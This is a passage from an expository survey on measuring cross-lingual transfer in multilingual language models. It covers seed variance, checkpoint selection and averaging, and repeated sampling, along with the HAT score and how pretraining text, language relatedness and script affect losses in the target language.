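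The ten runs give a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. The range of ten values from a normal distribution averages about 3.1 standard deviations, so the Thai range implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Two runs of the same method would then differ by up to $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.4 \approx 3.9$ points in 95% of cases, more than twice the margin for sampling test items.

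To have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of $\Delta$ points at the 5% level, when the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method. For a two-point improvement in Thai, this gives 11 runs. For French on MLDoc, where the range implies a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, it gives about 125.

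Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, use the same formula for large language models that they fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The training data were mostly Greek, so this is not zero-shot transfer, but the seed still mattered. Three runs of one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item Greek test, a wider spread than any effect of data or training method they were trying to interpret. They calculated that detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs per method, more than they could do. Three runs are too few to show whether scores usually vary this much or whether training occasionally goes wrong. The lowest-scoring run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of its low score may be due to formatting.

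Fine-tuning can be unstable in English too. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of about 3.6 points) over five seeds on COPA, the English original of the causal reasoning test XCOPA. On a test of detecting duplicate questions, the standard deviation was under 0.3. No seed was consistently better across tasks, so reusing one that worked well on another task doesn't solve the problem.

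### Ways to choose a better model

Keung and colleagues recommend publishing an oracle score beside the ordinary zero-shot score. For the oracle score, the researcher still trains on English labels but chooses the checkpoint with a development set in the target language, which avoids reporting an unusually bad checkpoint. The paper that introduced XLM-R had already used the labeled development sets of all the languages together to choose its checkpoint, so its XNLI scores are not strictly zero-shot.

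Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), in *Free Lunch*, object that oracle selection breaks the zero-shot rule and overstates what a developer without target-language labels could achieve. They add that anyone who has such labels should train on them. In their experiments on four tasks, the last checkpoint of models trained on 100 examples per target language scored 1.5 to 2.0 points higher than the oracle-selected checkpoint of models trained on 50. The oracle score is still useful for diagnosing how much of a poor result comes from choosing the wrong checkpoint.

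Chen and Ritter (2020), in *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained a second model to do the choosing. They had fine-tuned mBERT to recognise names in English, and 60 versions with different seeds and settings ranged from about 70 to 78 F1 in Spanish. Their selector takes two inputs: a summary of a version's internal representations of unlabelled text in the target language, and a numerical description of that language's features. From these it computes a score $s(m,l)$ for model $m$ in language $l$. The probability that one model beats another is

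$$P(m_i \text{ beats } m_j \text{ in } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(m_i,l)-s(m_j,l))}}.$$

The selector learns from other languages, known as pivots, for which labelled data show which of two models is better. It then ranks new models in a language for which it has no labels. In Spanish, it chose a model with an F1 of 75.7, while the model chosen using the English development set scored 74.6. Choosing with a full Spanish development set also gave 75.7, which was still below the best of the 60 models.

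Average gains over choosing a checkpoint with English data ranged from 0.9 points in part-of-speech tagging to 3.3 in identifying relations between entities. For eight low-resource languages missing from mBERT's pretraining text, the average gain was 4.7 points, compared with 7.1 from choosing with 100 labelled examples in the target language.

The selector needs labelled data in the pivot languages, but Chen and Ritter's results suggest that this data is more useful for training. On ten of the languages in their tagging test, choosing models with the selector instead of with English data raised average accuracy from 84.0% to 84.7%. Adding labelled data from five pivot languages to the training set, while still choosing models with English data, raised it to 88.5%. The selector makes more sense for someone who has finished models and cannot retrain them.

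Another way to choose a checkpoint needs translated sentences but no task labels. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (Li and Murray, 2023) measured how similar a model's vectors were for sentences and their translations. Greater similarity went with better transfer in two classification tasks, but with worse transfer in tasks that required writing, such as summarisation. A classifier should give a sentence and its translation the same label, but a summary of a Chinese text should be in Chinese, and a model that represents Chinese and English identically may write it in English.

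For writing tasks, Li and Murray therefore chose the checkpoint with the lowest similarity. They compared the results using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. On summarisation, this method came within 0.85 points of oracle selection, while English selection was 3.23 points behind. On story completion, the differences were 0.58 and 4.88 points. The method presumably works only among checkpoints that have already learned the task, since a model can have dissimilar vectors and still write poor summaries.

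Schmidt and colleagues avoid choosing altogether by averaging the weights of all the checkpoints in a run. If a run has $k$ checkpoints with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, the final model has weights

$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\theta_j.$$

They tested this with the base version of XLM-R, using five seeds.

| Task | Last checkpoint | Best on English | Average of checkpoints | Oracle selection |
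|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 61.8 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Question answering | 54.2 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Named entity recognition | 47.1 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

Averaging checkpoints needs no development data, and on natural language inference it scored higher than the oracle. An oracle score is therefore an upper limit only for choosing one checkpoint from a run, although Keung and colleagues describe it as the maximum achievable zero-shot accuracy. Averaging didn't help with tagging, and it can reduce performance when the training set is small, because early checkpoints may not have learned the task yet.

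*One For All & All For One* (2023), by the same three researchers, extended the method to runs with different seeds and settings, using 63 runs of XLM-R large for each task. In named entity recognition, using the English development set to select from more runs slightly lowered the score, from 41.1 with one run to 39.9 with ten. Averaging ten runs gave 48.4, close to the oracle's 49.9. Much of the benefit came from African news, which differed from the Wikipedia training data in genre as well as language. On Wikipedia text, averaging the checkpoints within a run made little difference. On XNLI, one run beat all the others by about a point but ranked third on the English development set.

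Averaging across runs works only if they share the same output layer, so the researchers trained one run first and used its output layer, frozen, in the others. Experiments still need to be repeated with different seeds, because in the first study the standard deviation across seeds for named entity recognition was 0.9 points even after averaging checkpoints. A researcher comparing two methods should run each with several seeds and publish the mean and standard deviation for every language, since an average over languages can hide a range as wide as the one in French.

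### Bias and variance in large language models

Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-5 with a new seed, but they can ask it the same question again. The answers often vary, and Piratla and colleagues use this variation to distinguish two kinds of error in a target language. In a biased error, the model's most likely answer differs from its most likely answer in the source language. In an unbiased error, the most likely answer is the same in both languages but has a lower probability in the target language, so other answers come up more often.

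Their account gives each possible answer $k$ a preference score $z_k$ and a probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the model more consistent. An unbiased error keeps the scores and lowers $\alpha$. Suppose that there are only two possible answers and that the model gives the right one 90% of the time in Hindi, which is odds of 9 to 1. If $\alpha$ is half as large in Hebrew, the odds there are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the model is right 75% of the time. Asking 11 times and taking the most common answer would raise its accuracy in Hebrew to about 97%. If the model instead had a bias and gave the right answer only 25% of the time, the same vote would lower its accuracy to about 3%.

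Piratla and colleagues took ten answers per question in each language from five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from ECLeKTic and a version of MMLU that mixes languages within a question. Combining more answers brought the source and target answers steadily closer. With ten, they estimated that the two were equivalent for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of MMLU questions. When a model answered consistently in the source language, its most common answer in the target language was nearly always the same. Their account predicts both results if most errors are unbiased.

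They conclude that variance causes most of the gap, but the 90% and 95% are shares of all questions, including those the model answered correctly in both languages. If a model had no trouble with 80% of the questions, and half of its errors on the rest were biased, the estimate would still be 90%. The measure for ECLeKTic also compares numerical representations of the answers, and two answers that give different years may have similar representations. The experiments show that variance matters, but its share of the gap could be well below 90%.

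Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is not a substitute for repeated sampling. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti was established (1992). At the default temperature, the model's answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. At a temperature of zero, it answered 1986 every time.

Adding five translations of the question to the prompt raised the share of ECLeKTic questions that the model answered correctly in both languages from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. These translations came from the test itself, and an ordinary user would have to make their own. In another experiment, keeping names in their source-language form closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be recognising a name in another language or script.

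Repeated sampling can correct an error only if the right answer is already the most common one. It can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and Piratla and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for languages missing from a model's training data. Evaluators can still use repeated sampling to diagnose a problem. If a vote over ten answers closes most of the gap between Hindi and Hebrew, the model has learned the facts but produces them unreliably in Hebrew. A single answer per question would not show this. The HAT score, a measure of transfer, uses pass rates over ten samples.

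## Measuring transfer when English accuracy also rises

In many image-recognition tests, a model's accuracy on data like its training set predicts its accuracy on shifted data almost exactly, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted these two accuracies against each other for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. On axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, the points usually fell close to a straight line.

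For 1,060 models trained on a collection of small photographs, a line relating accuracy on that collection to accuracy on a later re-creation of it had an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. For models tested on satellite images from later years, $R^2$ was 0.984. Training for longer or on more of the same data moved models only along the line.

A model that improves on shifted data may therefore just be a better model in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) accounts for this by subtracting the accuracy that the line predicts. With $A_S$ for accuracy on the standard test, $A_T$ for accuracy on the shifted test and $\beta$ for the prediction, effective robustness is

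$$\rho = A_T - \beta(A_S).$$

The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can fail. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on shifted data.

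### The same line across languages

Bajpai and colleagues found a similar line when they plotted 20 models' source-language accuracy against their average target-language accuracy. The $R^2$ was above 0.94 on ECLeKTic, corrected MGSM and MMLU-ProX-Lite. Some of the 20 are the same model with different reasoning settings, so the data points are not all independent.

The usual measures of transfer are hard to interpret when English accuracy also rises. Suppose that a model always keeps 80% of its English accuracy in other languages. If its English accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, its target-language accuracy rises from 24% to 72% and its transfer gap widens from 6 points to 18. Transfer has improved greatly if measured by target-language accuracy and become much worse if measured by the gap, even though the share that carries over is still 80%.

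Even with an $R^2$ of 0.94, models with similar English accuracy can differ by several points in other languages. Target accuracy on MMLU-ProX-Lite ranged from 14.2% to 83.0%, so models could typically be about 5 points from the line. GPT-OSS-20B scored 74.0% in English and 66.3% in the other languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.5% and 73.4%. The line is also compatible with the mBERT runs that had nearly equal English scores but very different Japanese ones, because those runs would cover only a tiny part of its length.

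### Four measures

The pass rate for a question is the share of repeated attempts that a model gets right. Let $s$ be the pass rate in the source language, and let $f(s)$ be the average target-language pass rate for questions with that source pass rate. Bajpai and colleagues call the curve $f$ the transfer profile. Perfect transfer means $f(s)=s$. If $p(s)$ describes how common each source pass rate is, the four measures are as follows:

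| Measure | Definition | Value under perfect transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | $\int_0^1 f(s)\,p(s)\,ds$ | The source accuracy |
| Transfer gap | $\int_0^1 (s-f(s))\,p(s)\,ds$ | 0 |
| Transfer score | $\dfrac{\int_0^1 s\,f(s)\,p(s)\,ds}{\int_0^1 s\,p(s)\,ds}$ | Between the source accuracy and 1 |
| HAT score | $2\int_0^1 f(s)\,ds$ | 1 |

The first three depend on $p(s)$, so they can change when a model improves in the source language even if its transfer profile stays the same. The Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score leaves out $p(s)$ and gives every source pass rate equal weight. It includes a factor of 2 because the area under the line of perfect transfer is one half.

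The transfer score is the one from ECLeKTic, which counts only questions answered correctly in the source language. If source pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect transfer gives a transfer score of only

$$\frac{\int_0^1 s^2\,ds}{\int_0^1 s\,ds}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The missing third comes from variation between attempts, not from language. A model that gets a question right half the time in Hindi will often give one right and one wrong answer when asked twice in Hindi, and the same happens if the second attempt is in Hebrew.

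Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model can get a high transfer score if it knows very few facts but can give those few in every language, so they use overall success as their main measure. In the Qwen 2.5 family, overall success kept rising with model size, but the transfer score rose by only about 7 points between the 14-billion-parameter model and one more than five times as large. Most of the gain in overall success over that range came from knowing more facts in the source language.

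To estimate the HAT score, Bajpai and colleagues ask each question ten times in each language and fit a straight line through the origin, $f(s)=ms$. The score is then simply the slope:

$$2\int_0^1 ms\,ds=m, \qquad \hat m=\frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the source and target pass rates for question $i$, with $t_i$ averaged over the target languages.

### A worked example

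Suppose that a test has four questions with these pass rates:

| Question | Source, $s$ | Target, $t$ | $st$ | $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **2.0** | **1.60** | **1.93** |

Source accuracy is $2.5/4=0.625$ and target accuracy is $2.0/4=0.5$, so the transfer gap is 0.125. The transfer score is $1.60/2.5=0.64$, and the HAT score is $1.60/1.93\approx0.83$.

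Perfect transfer on these questions would give a transfer score of $1.93/2.5\approx0.77$. Dividing the actual score of 0.64 by this gives 0.83 again. The estimated HAT score is therefore the transfer score divided by the score that perfect transfer would give on the same questions.

The correction works only with repeated attempts. With a single attempt in the source language, $s$ is either 0 or 1, so $s^2=s$ and the two scores are identical. Ten attempts remove most of the problem, but random variation in the source pass rates still lowers the slope. With perfect transfer and evenly spread pass rates, the expected estimate is about 0.95. In a check on Gemma 3 4B, using 5, 10 or 20 attempts changed the HAT score by at most 0.03 on each benchmark.

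### Where the measures disagree

Two pairs of models from the 2026 study show how the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

| Test | Model | Target accuracy | Gap (points) | HAT score | 95% interval for HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0% | 1.6 | 0.801 | 0.747–0.853 |
| ECLeKTic | GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 2.4 | 0.822 | 0.779–0.861 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Gemma 3 1B | 14.2% | 2.7 | 0.584 | 0.523–0.641 |
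| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Gemma 3 27B | 39.4% | 6.4 | 0.772 | 0.744–0.801 |

The larger GPT-OSS model answered more of the ECLeKTic questions correctly in other languages, but it also answered more of them correctly in their source language, 27.8% against 19.6%. The transfer score rose from 53.5% to 61.0%, mainly because the larger model answers more consistently. The transfer profiles of the two models overlap, and both HAT scores are close to 0.82. The intervals around the HAT scores are wide enough to allow a real change of several hundredths in either direction, so the result is evidence against a large improvement but doesn't rule out a small one.

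From the 1B to the 27B Gemma model, the gap more than doubled while the HAT score rose. The 1B model scored only 16.9% in English on a test where guessing gives about 10%, so it had little accuracy to lose. After subtracting 10 points for guessing, the 1B model keeps 4.2 of its 6.9 points in other languages (61%), while the 27B model keeps 29.4 of 35.8 (82%). This rough check agrees with the HAT scores, but it is sensitive to small errors, and the 95% interval for the 1B model's gap runs from 0.8 to 4.7 points.

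The gap and the HAT score sometimes agree. On corrected MGSM, where lucky guesses are rare, the gap narrowed from 24.7 points for Gemma 3 1B to 4.1 for the 27B model, and the HAT score rose from 0.477 to 0.953.

Bajpai and colleagues conclude that transfer in small models "is not broken", since the models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters mostly had HAT scores between 0.5 and 0.8. These models look much worse when judged by their accuracy in the target languages. Gemma 3 1B answered only 4.6% of ECLeKTic questions correctly in those languages, but it had few facts to transfer. Its HAT score of 0.482 still means that it failed to transfer about half of what it knew.

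Reasoning before answering made a larger difference than many changes of model did. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's HAT score on ECLeKTic from 0.604 to 0.817. Reasoning was 15% longer on average for target-language questions than for source-language ones, which suggests the model uses some of it to bridge the languages, though Bajpai and colleagues did not see it explicitly translate whole prompts.

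### Progress over time

Bajpai and colleagues looked for progress by comparing eight models with training cutoffs before January 2025 to twelve with later cutoffs. If transfer had improved, the newer models should lie on a separate line, closer to perfect transfer.

Some of the twelve new models may not be better at transfer, so a search was used to choose which of them to group with the older models. It tried every set of at least three new models, fitted one line to that set and another to all the remaining models, and kept the grouping with the smallest total error. The median HAT scores of the two groups were 0.90 and 0.97 on corrected MGSM, and 0.75 and 0.93 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. On ECLeKTic, the search found no clear difference.

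This method can exaggerate progress, because it moves new models that perform like old ones into the old group. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, it moved five, including Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data end later than those of any other model in the study. The researchers therefore also compared the models strictly by date, using held-out questions:

| Test | Before January 2025 | January 2025 or later |
|---|---|---|
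| Corrected MGSM | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 0.732 | 0.884 |
| ECLeKTic | 0.652 | 0.750 |

The improvement on the two reasoning tests remains, though it is smaller on MMLU-ProX-Lite. There is now an improvement on ECLeKTic too, and the 95% intervals for its two medians do not overlap (0.610–0.698 and 0.709–0.782). So the finding that factual transfer has stalled depends on the grouping.

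Comparing models by date also mixes the effect of time with the effect of model type. All eight older models are open-weight, and six of them have 30 billion parameters or fewer and come from the Gemma and Qwen families. Eight of the twelve newer entries are commercial Gemini and Claude models, including five versions of Gemini Flash with different reasoning settings. The gains are smaller between similar models. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, the HAT score rose from 0.772 to 0.847 on MMLU-ProX-Lite and from 0.638 to 0.686 on ECLeKTic. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 0.817 to 0.846 on ECLeKTic. The intervals overlap in both ECLeKTic comparisons. Transfer has probably improved, but by less than the difference in medians.

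### Problems with the HAT score

The definition gives equal weight to every source pass rate, but the estimate uses a least-squares line through the origin, which gives most weight to questions with high source pass rates. This is harmless if the transfer profile is a straight line. If it is curved, the score again depends on the distribution of source pass rates.

Suppose two models share the curved profile $f(s)=s^2$, for which the exact HAT score is 0.67. One has source pass rates of 0.2 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest, and its fitted slope is 0.56. The other has pass rates of 0.4 and 1.0, and its slope is 0.92. The second model's slope is higher only because the model does better in the source language, so comparing slopes would wrongly suggest that it transfers far better.

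There is reason to expect the profile to be curved. Piratla and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the HAT study, attribute most cross-lingual errors to less consistent answers in the target language. Suppose there are ten possible answers, the nine wrong ones are equally likely, and the consistency parameter $\alpha$ is half as large in the target language. Source pass rates of 50%, 90% and 99% then correspond to target pass rates of 25%, 50% and 77%. The profile is steepest at high source pass rates, where most questions fall for the best models.

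Bajpai and colleagues tested the assumption by fitting a flexible curve and a line that need not pass through the origin. On ECLeKTic and MMLU-ProX-Lite, both gave nearly the same model rankings as the original method (rank correlations of at least 0.95). The line with a free intercept fitted MMLU-ProX-Lite better, raising the median $R^2$ from 0.77 to 0.89. This makes sense for a multiple-choice test, where a model that always misses a question in English can still guess it correctly in another language.

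On corrected MGSM, the line through the origin fits poorly. Its median $R^2$ was 0.47, and the rank correlations with the two alternatives were only 0.65 and 0.84. Strong models solve most of the problems every time in English, so their pass rates vary too little to estimate a slope well. For these models, the HAT score is nearly the same as target accuracy divided by source accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B had a target accuracy of 97.0% and a source accuracy of 99.6%, and both the ratio and its HAT score are 0.974.

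Contamination is a separate problem because a model trained on the test questions and their translations can score close to 1 without having transferred anything. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on these public tests, so contamination could also account for some of the apparent progress.

Ordinary training data in the target languages can have a similar effect. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examined image models that had seemed unusually robust when researchers adjusted only for accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Their advantage shrank considerably when the researchers adjusted for accuracy on several test sets that together covered the models' different training data. By analogy, a high HAT score in Swahili may mean that the developer trained the model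 on Swahili mathematics. A user benefits either way, but only transfer from English would suggest that the model can cope with a language in which it had no mathematical training data.

The HAT score also takes a lot of compute and is imprecise. Ten attempts at each of MMLU-ProX-Lite's 588 questions in 29 languages require 170,520 answers per model, compared with 17,052 for one attempt. Even so, its intervals are usually wider than the transfer score's, especially when the source pass rates vary little or are mostly low. For Gemma 3 1B on ECLeKTic, the HAT interval runs from 0.35 to 0.61 and the transfer score interval from 0.26 to 0.38.

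### When to use the plain gap

Bajpai and colleagues still recommend the older measures when source performance is constant. If a model scores 80% in English, 75% in German and 60% in Swahili, the gaps of 5 and 20 points are directly comparable because both are measured from the same English score. Gaps from two different models are also comparable if their English scores are nearly equal.

The gap is also informative when it narrows while English accuracy rises, because it would have widened if the same share of accuracy had carried over. From mBERT to XLM-R, for example, the XNLI gap narrowed by about 6 points while the English score rose by about 8. The HAT score is more useful when both the gap and English accuracy rise, as they did for the Gemma models on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

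Comparing results from different tests requires another adjustment. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) divides each score by the score a typical model would get in that language on that task. Haitian Creole ranked among the ten best-served languages by average score only because its one test was easy, and it ranked 34th after adjustment. Fine-tuned mBERT had lower adjusted scores than GPT-4, but they varied less across languages. Because this method compares models with each other, a poor score will look normal in a language where every model does badly.

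Someone choosing a model for Swahili speakers should look first at its accuracy in Swahili. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) warns that most measures of inequality between languages give "perfect parity" both to a model that is equally bad in every language and to one that is equally good. The HAT score has the same weakness, since a model that reliably answers the same 10% of questions correctly in every language would score 1. Evaluators should therefore publish the HAT score together with accuracy in the source and target languages.

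## Which languages lose most

XLM-R loses an average of 10.2 points on XNLI, with losses ranging from 5.0 points in Spanish to 17.5 in Swahili. Swahili has much less pretraining text than Spanish, it is unrelated to English, and tokenizers tend to break its words into more pieces. These disadvantages usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes to the loss. The evidence is most consistent for the amount of text, but its importance varies with the task.

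### Amount of pretraining text

A model learns what words mean from the contexts in which they appear. In a language with little text, most words appear in few contexts, so the model represents them poorly. A classifier trained on English labels then has less information to use when it is applied to that language.

Hu and colleagues correlated XTREME scores with the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

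| Task | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| PAWS-X | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| XQuAD | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| MLQA | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| BUCC | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Tatoeba | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| POS | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| NER | 0.35 | 0.27 |

For mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, the correlation is around 0.8 on most tasks but only about 0.35 on tagging and entity recognition. XLM-R's correlations are lower, at least partly because it was trained on text from the wider web.

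The published correlations include English, which has by far the largest Wikipedia and is also the language of the training labels. Its high scores therefore raise the correlation for a reason unrelated to pretraining. Without English, mBERT's correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.57 on TyDiQA-GoldP and from 0.87 to 0.60 on MLQA. On XNLI it barely changes, from 0.79 to 0.78, and it rises to 0.88 if article counts are put on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase is the same size.

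Developers can show a model the same text repeatedly, but the benefit runs out. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to find out how a model's prediction error in a language depends on its size and its training text. They express the text as an effective amount,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\,S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}}),$$

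where $D_t$ is the number of tokens (words and word pieces) the model reads in the target language, $D_i$ is the number in another language $i$, and the weight $\tau_i$ measures how much that language helps. The function $S$ discounts repetition. If a language has only $U$ tokens of distinct text and the model reads $D > U$, then

$$S(D) = U\left[1 + \frac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right].$$

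Suppose that Swahili has 1 billion distinct tokens and that $\lambda = 0.5$ (both numbers are invented). Training on the Swahili tokens ten times counts as 2.98 billion tokens, and no number of repetitions can raise that total above 3 billion. If the model also trains once on 100 billion tokens of English, and each English token counts as 0.05 of a Swahili token, English adds 5 billion and makes up most of the effective Swahili data.

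In the experiments, repetition had diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili. Giving the most common other languages in the training mix their own weights raised the formula's $R^2$ on new mixtures from 0.66 to 0.82, so the choice of other languages matters as well as the amount of text they add.

Adding languages can also hurt performance, because they compete for the capacity of a fixed-size model. Longpre and colleagues found that this penalty shrinks as models grow. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its definition of a perfect multilingual representation, the required capacity grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The proof does not show that training would produce such a representation.

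### Relatedness to English

Related languages share grammar and vocabulary, so patterns learned from labelled English text are more likely to hold in Dutch than in Japanese. Hu and colleagues found that mBERT did best on the Germanic, Romance and Slavic branches of Indo-European. XLM-R also did better on Indo-European languages than on Sino-Tibetan, Japonic, Koreanic and Niger-Congo ones.

These results can't separate the effect of language family from that of resource level. After English, the six XTREME languages with the most Wikipedia articles are German, French, Dutch, Russian, Italian and Spanish, all Indo-European. The only two Niger-Congo languages, Swahili and Yoruba, have about 50,000 and 30,000 articles. A low average for Niger-Congo could therefore reflect the languages' grammar, their shortage of text or both.

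A few languages break the pattern. Afrikaans is closely related to English but has little text, while Vietnamese and Japanese have plenty of text but are unrelated to English. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and Japanese does not. Their mBERT scores were as follows:

| Language | Wikipedia articles | Tagging | Entity recognition | Retrieval (Tatoeba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 90,000 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 42.7 |
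| Vietnamese | 1.24 million | 53.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Japanese | 1.18 million | 49.2 | 29.0 | 42.0 |

In tagging, Afrikaans is far ahead of Vietnamese and Japanese, which suggests that grammar matters. In entity recognition, Vietnamese is close to Afrikaans and Japanese is far behind, which suggests that script matters. Afrikaans loses its lead in retrieval, where the amount of text correlates more strongly with scores. Three languages are too few to prove much, especially as the tagging and entity tests have different items in each language, but they show why a single ranking of causes is unlikely to fit every task.

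Another way to separate family from resource level is to give every language the same amount of text. Malkin, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2022), in *A Balanced Data Approach for Evaluating Cross-Lingual Transfer*, took 10 million characters of Wikipedia in each of 22 languages and trained a small BERT model on every pair. They measured how much the second language improved the prediction of hidden words in the first. Sharing a family made no significant difference, but sharing a script did, with different-script pairs producing both the largest gains and a higher proportion of losses.

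Longpre and colleagues, using models with 2 billion parameters, found that language family and script both had significant effects. Their transfer score is zero when the second language neither helps nor hinders. It averaged −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for other pairs, so languages that shared a script interfered less with each other. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Malkin and colleagues balanced the amount of text across languages but used tiny models, while the languages in Longpre and colleagues' study had very different amounts of text. Both studies measured how well models predict text, which may not follow the same pattern as accuracy on a task.

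### Which kind of similarity matters

Languages can resemble one another in grammar, vocabulary, sounds or spelling. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) compared measures of these similarities across 263 languages from 33 families. They studied part-of-speech tagging, topic classification and dependency parsing, in which a model works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. For each target language, they correlated each similarity measure with the scores of models trained on different source languages, then averaged the correlations across the target languages.

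| Task and input | Strongest predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Similar syntax | 0.57 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Similar syntax | 0.37 |
| Topics, from counts of character sequences | Shared three-character sequences | 0.65 |
| The same, with all text converted to Latin letters | Similar basic vocabulary | 0.61 |
| Topics, from mBERT's representations | Shared characters | 0.27 |

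The topic classifiers all used the same sentences, translated into 194 languages, and differed only in the form of their input. A model that counts character sequences can transfer only between languages that share those sequences, so similarity in spelling and vocabulary predicted its scores well. When the input was mBERT's representations, no kind of similarity between languages predicted much.

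These correlations help someone choose a source language for a target such as Finnish, but they don't show which languages lose most when the source is English. Another of the paper's results comes closer to that because it compares targets. Average accuracy on topics was 68.3% when mBERT's pretraining data included both the source and the target language, 46.5% when it included only the target, 36.1% when it included only the source, and 33.2% when it included neither. So when the source was in the pretraining data, targets that were missing from it scored 32 points lower than targets that were included.

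Pretraining also affects how well similarity between languages predicts transfer. In parsing, the correlation between transfer performance and syntactic similarity rose from 0.57 to 0.69 when Blaschke and colleagues counted only target languages in mBERT's pretraining data.

### Script

A shared script lets a model reuse word pieces. "Berlin" is the same string in English, German and Swahili, but Georgian and Hebrew spell it in letters that never occur in English training data. The effect also appears within Georgian, where language family and resource level are constant. In Georgian entity recognition, mBERT correctly labelled 89.6% of names written in Latin letters, but only 70.2% of names that were absent from the English training data, most of which were presumably in Georgian script. Part of the gap may arise because names in Latin letters in Georgian articles are often foreign names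 that also occur in mBERT's pretraining text in other languages.

Changing the script alone does little to help a classifier transfer between languages. When Blaschke and colleagues converted all their text to Latin letters, classifiers that counted character sequences improved only from 20.1% to 22.5% across languages, while those using mBERT's representations scored 42.6%.

In 2026, Bajpai and colleagues calculated HAT scores for language models, separating target languages that share a script with the source language from those that don't. The scores below are averages over all their models, on a scale where perfect transfer is 100.

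| Test | Same script | Different script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | 79.1 | 61.7 | 17.4 |
| Corrected MGSM | 89.6 | 89.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 79.0 | 80.9 | −1.9 |

Only ECLeKTic, which tests factual recall, shows a clear loss. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that the model has to match names across languages before it can recall such facts, whereas maths and multiple-choice questions mainly require reasoning. For example, a Hebrew question about a German voice actor contains his name in Hebrew letters, and the model must connect that spelling with the one it learned from German text. It can solve a maths problem about someone buying apples without recognising the person's name. Piratla and colleagues found that leaving names in their original form closes much of the gap, which fits this explanation.

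The lack of a difference on the other two tests is harder to interpret. Their source language is English, so the same-script group contains languages written in Latin script. On MMLU-ProX-Lite these include Swahili, Yoruba and Wolof, while the other group includes Chinese and Japanese, which have far more text. The disadvantage of having less text could be cancelling out a benefit from sharing a script.

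### How the tokenizer splits words

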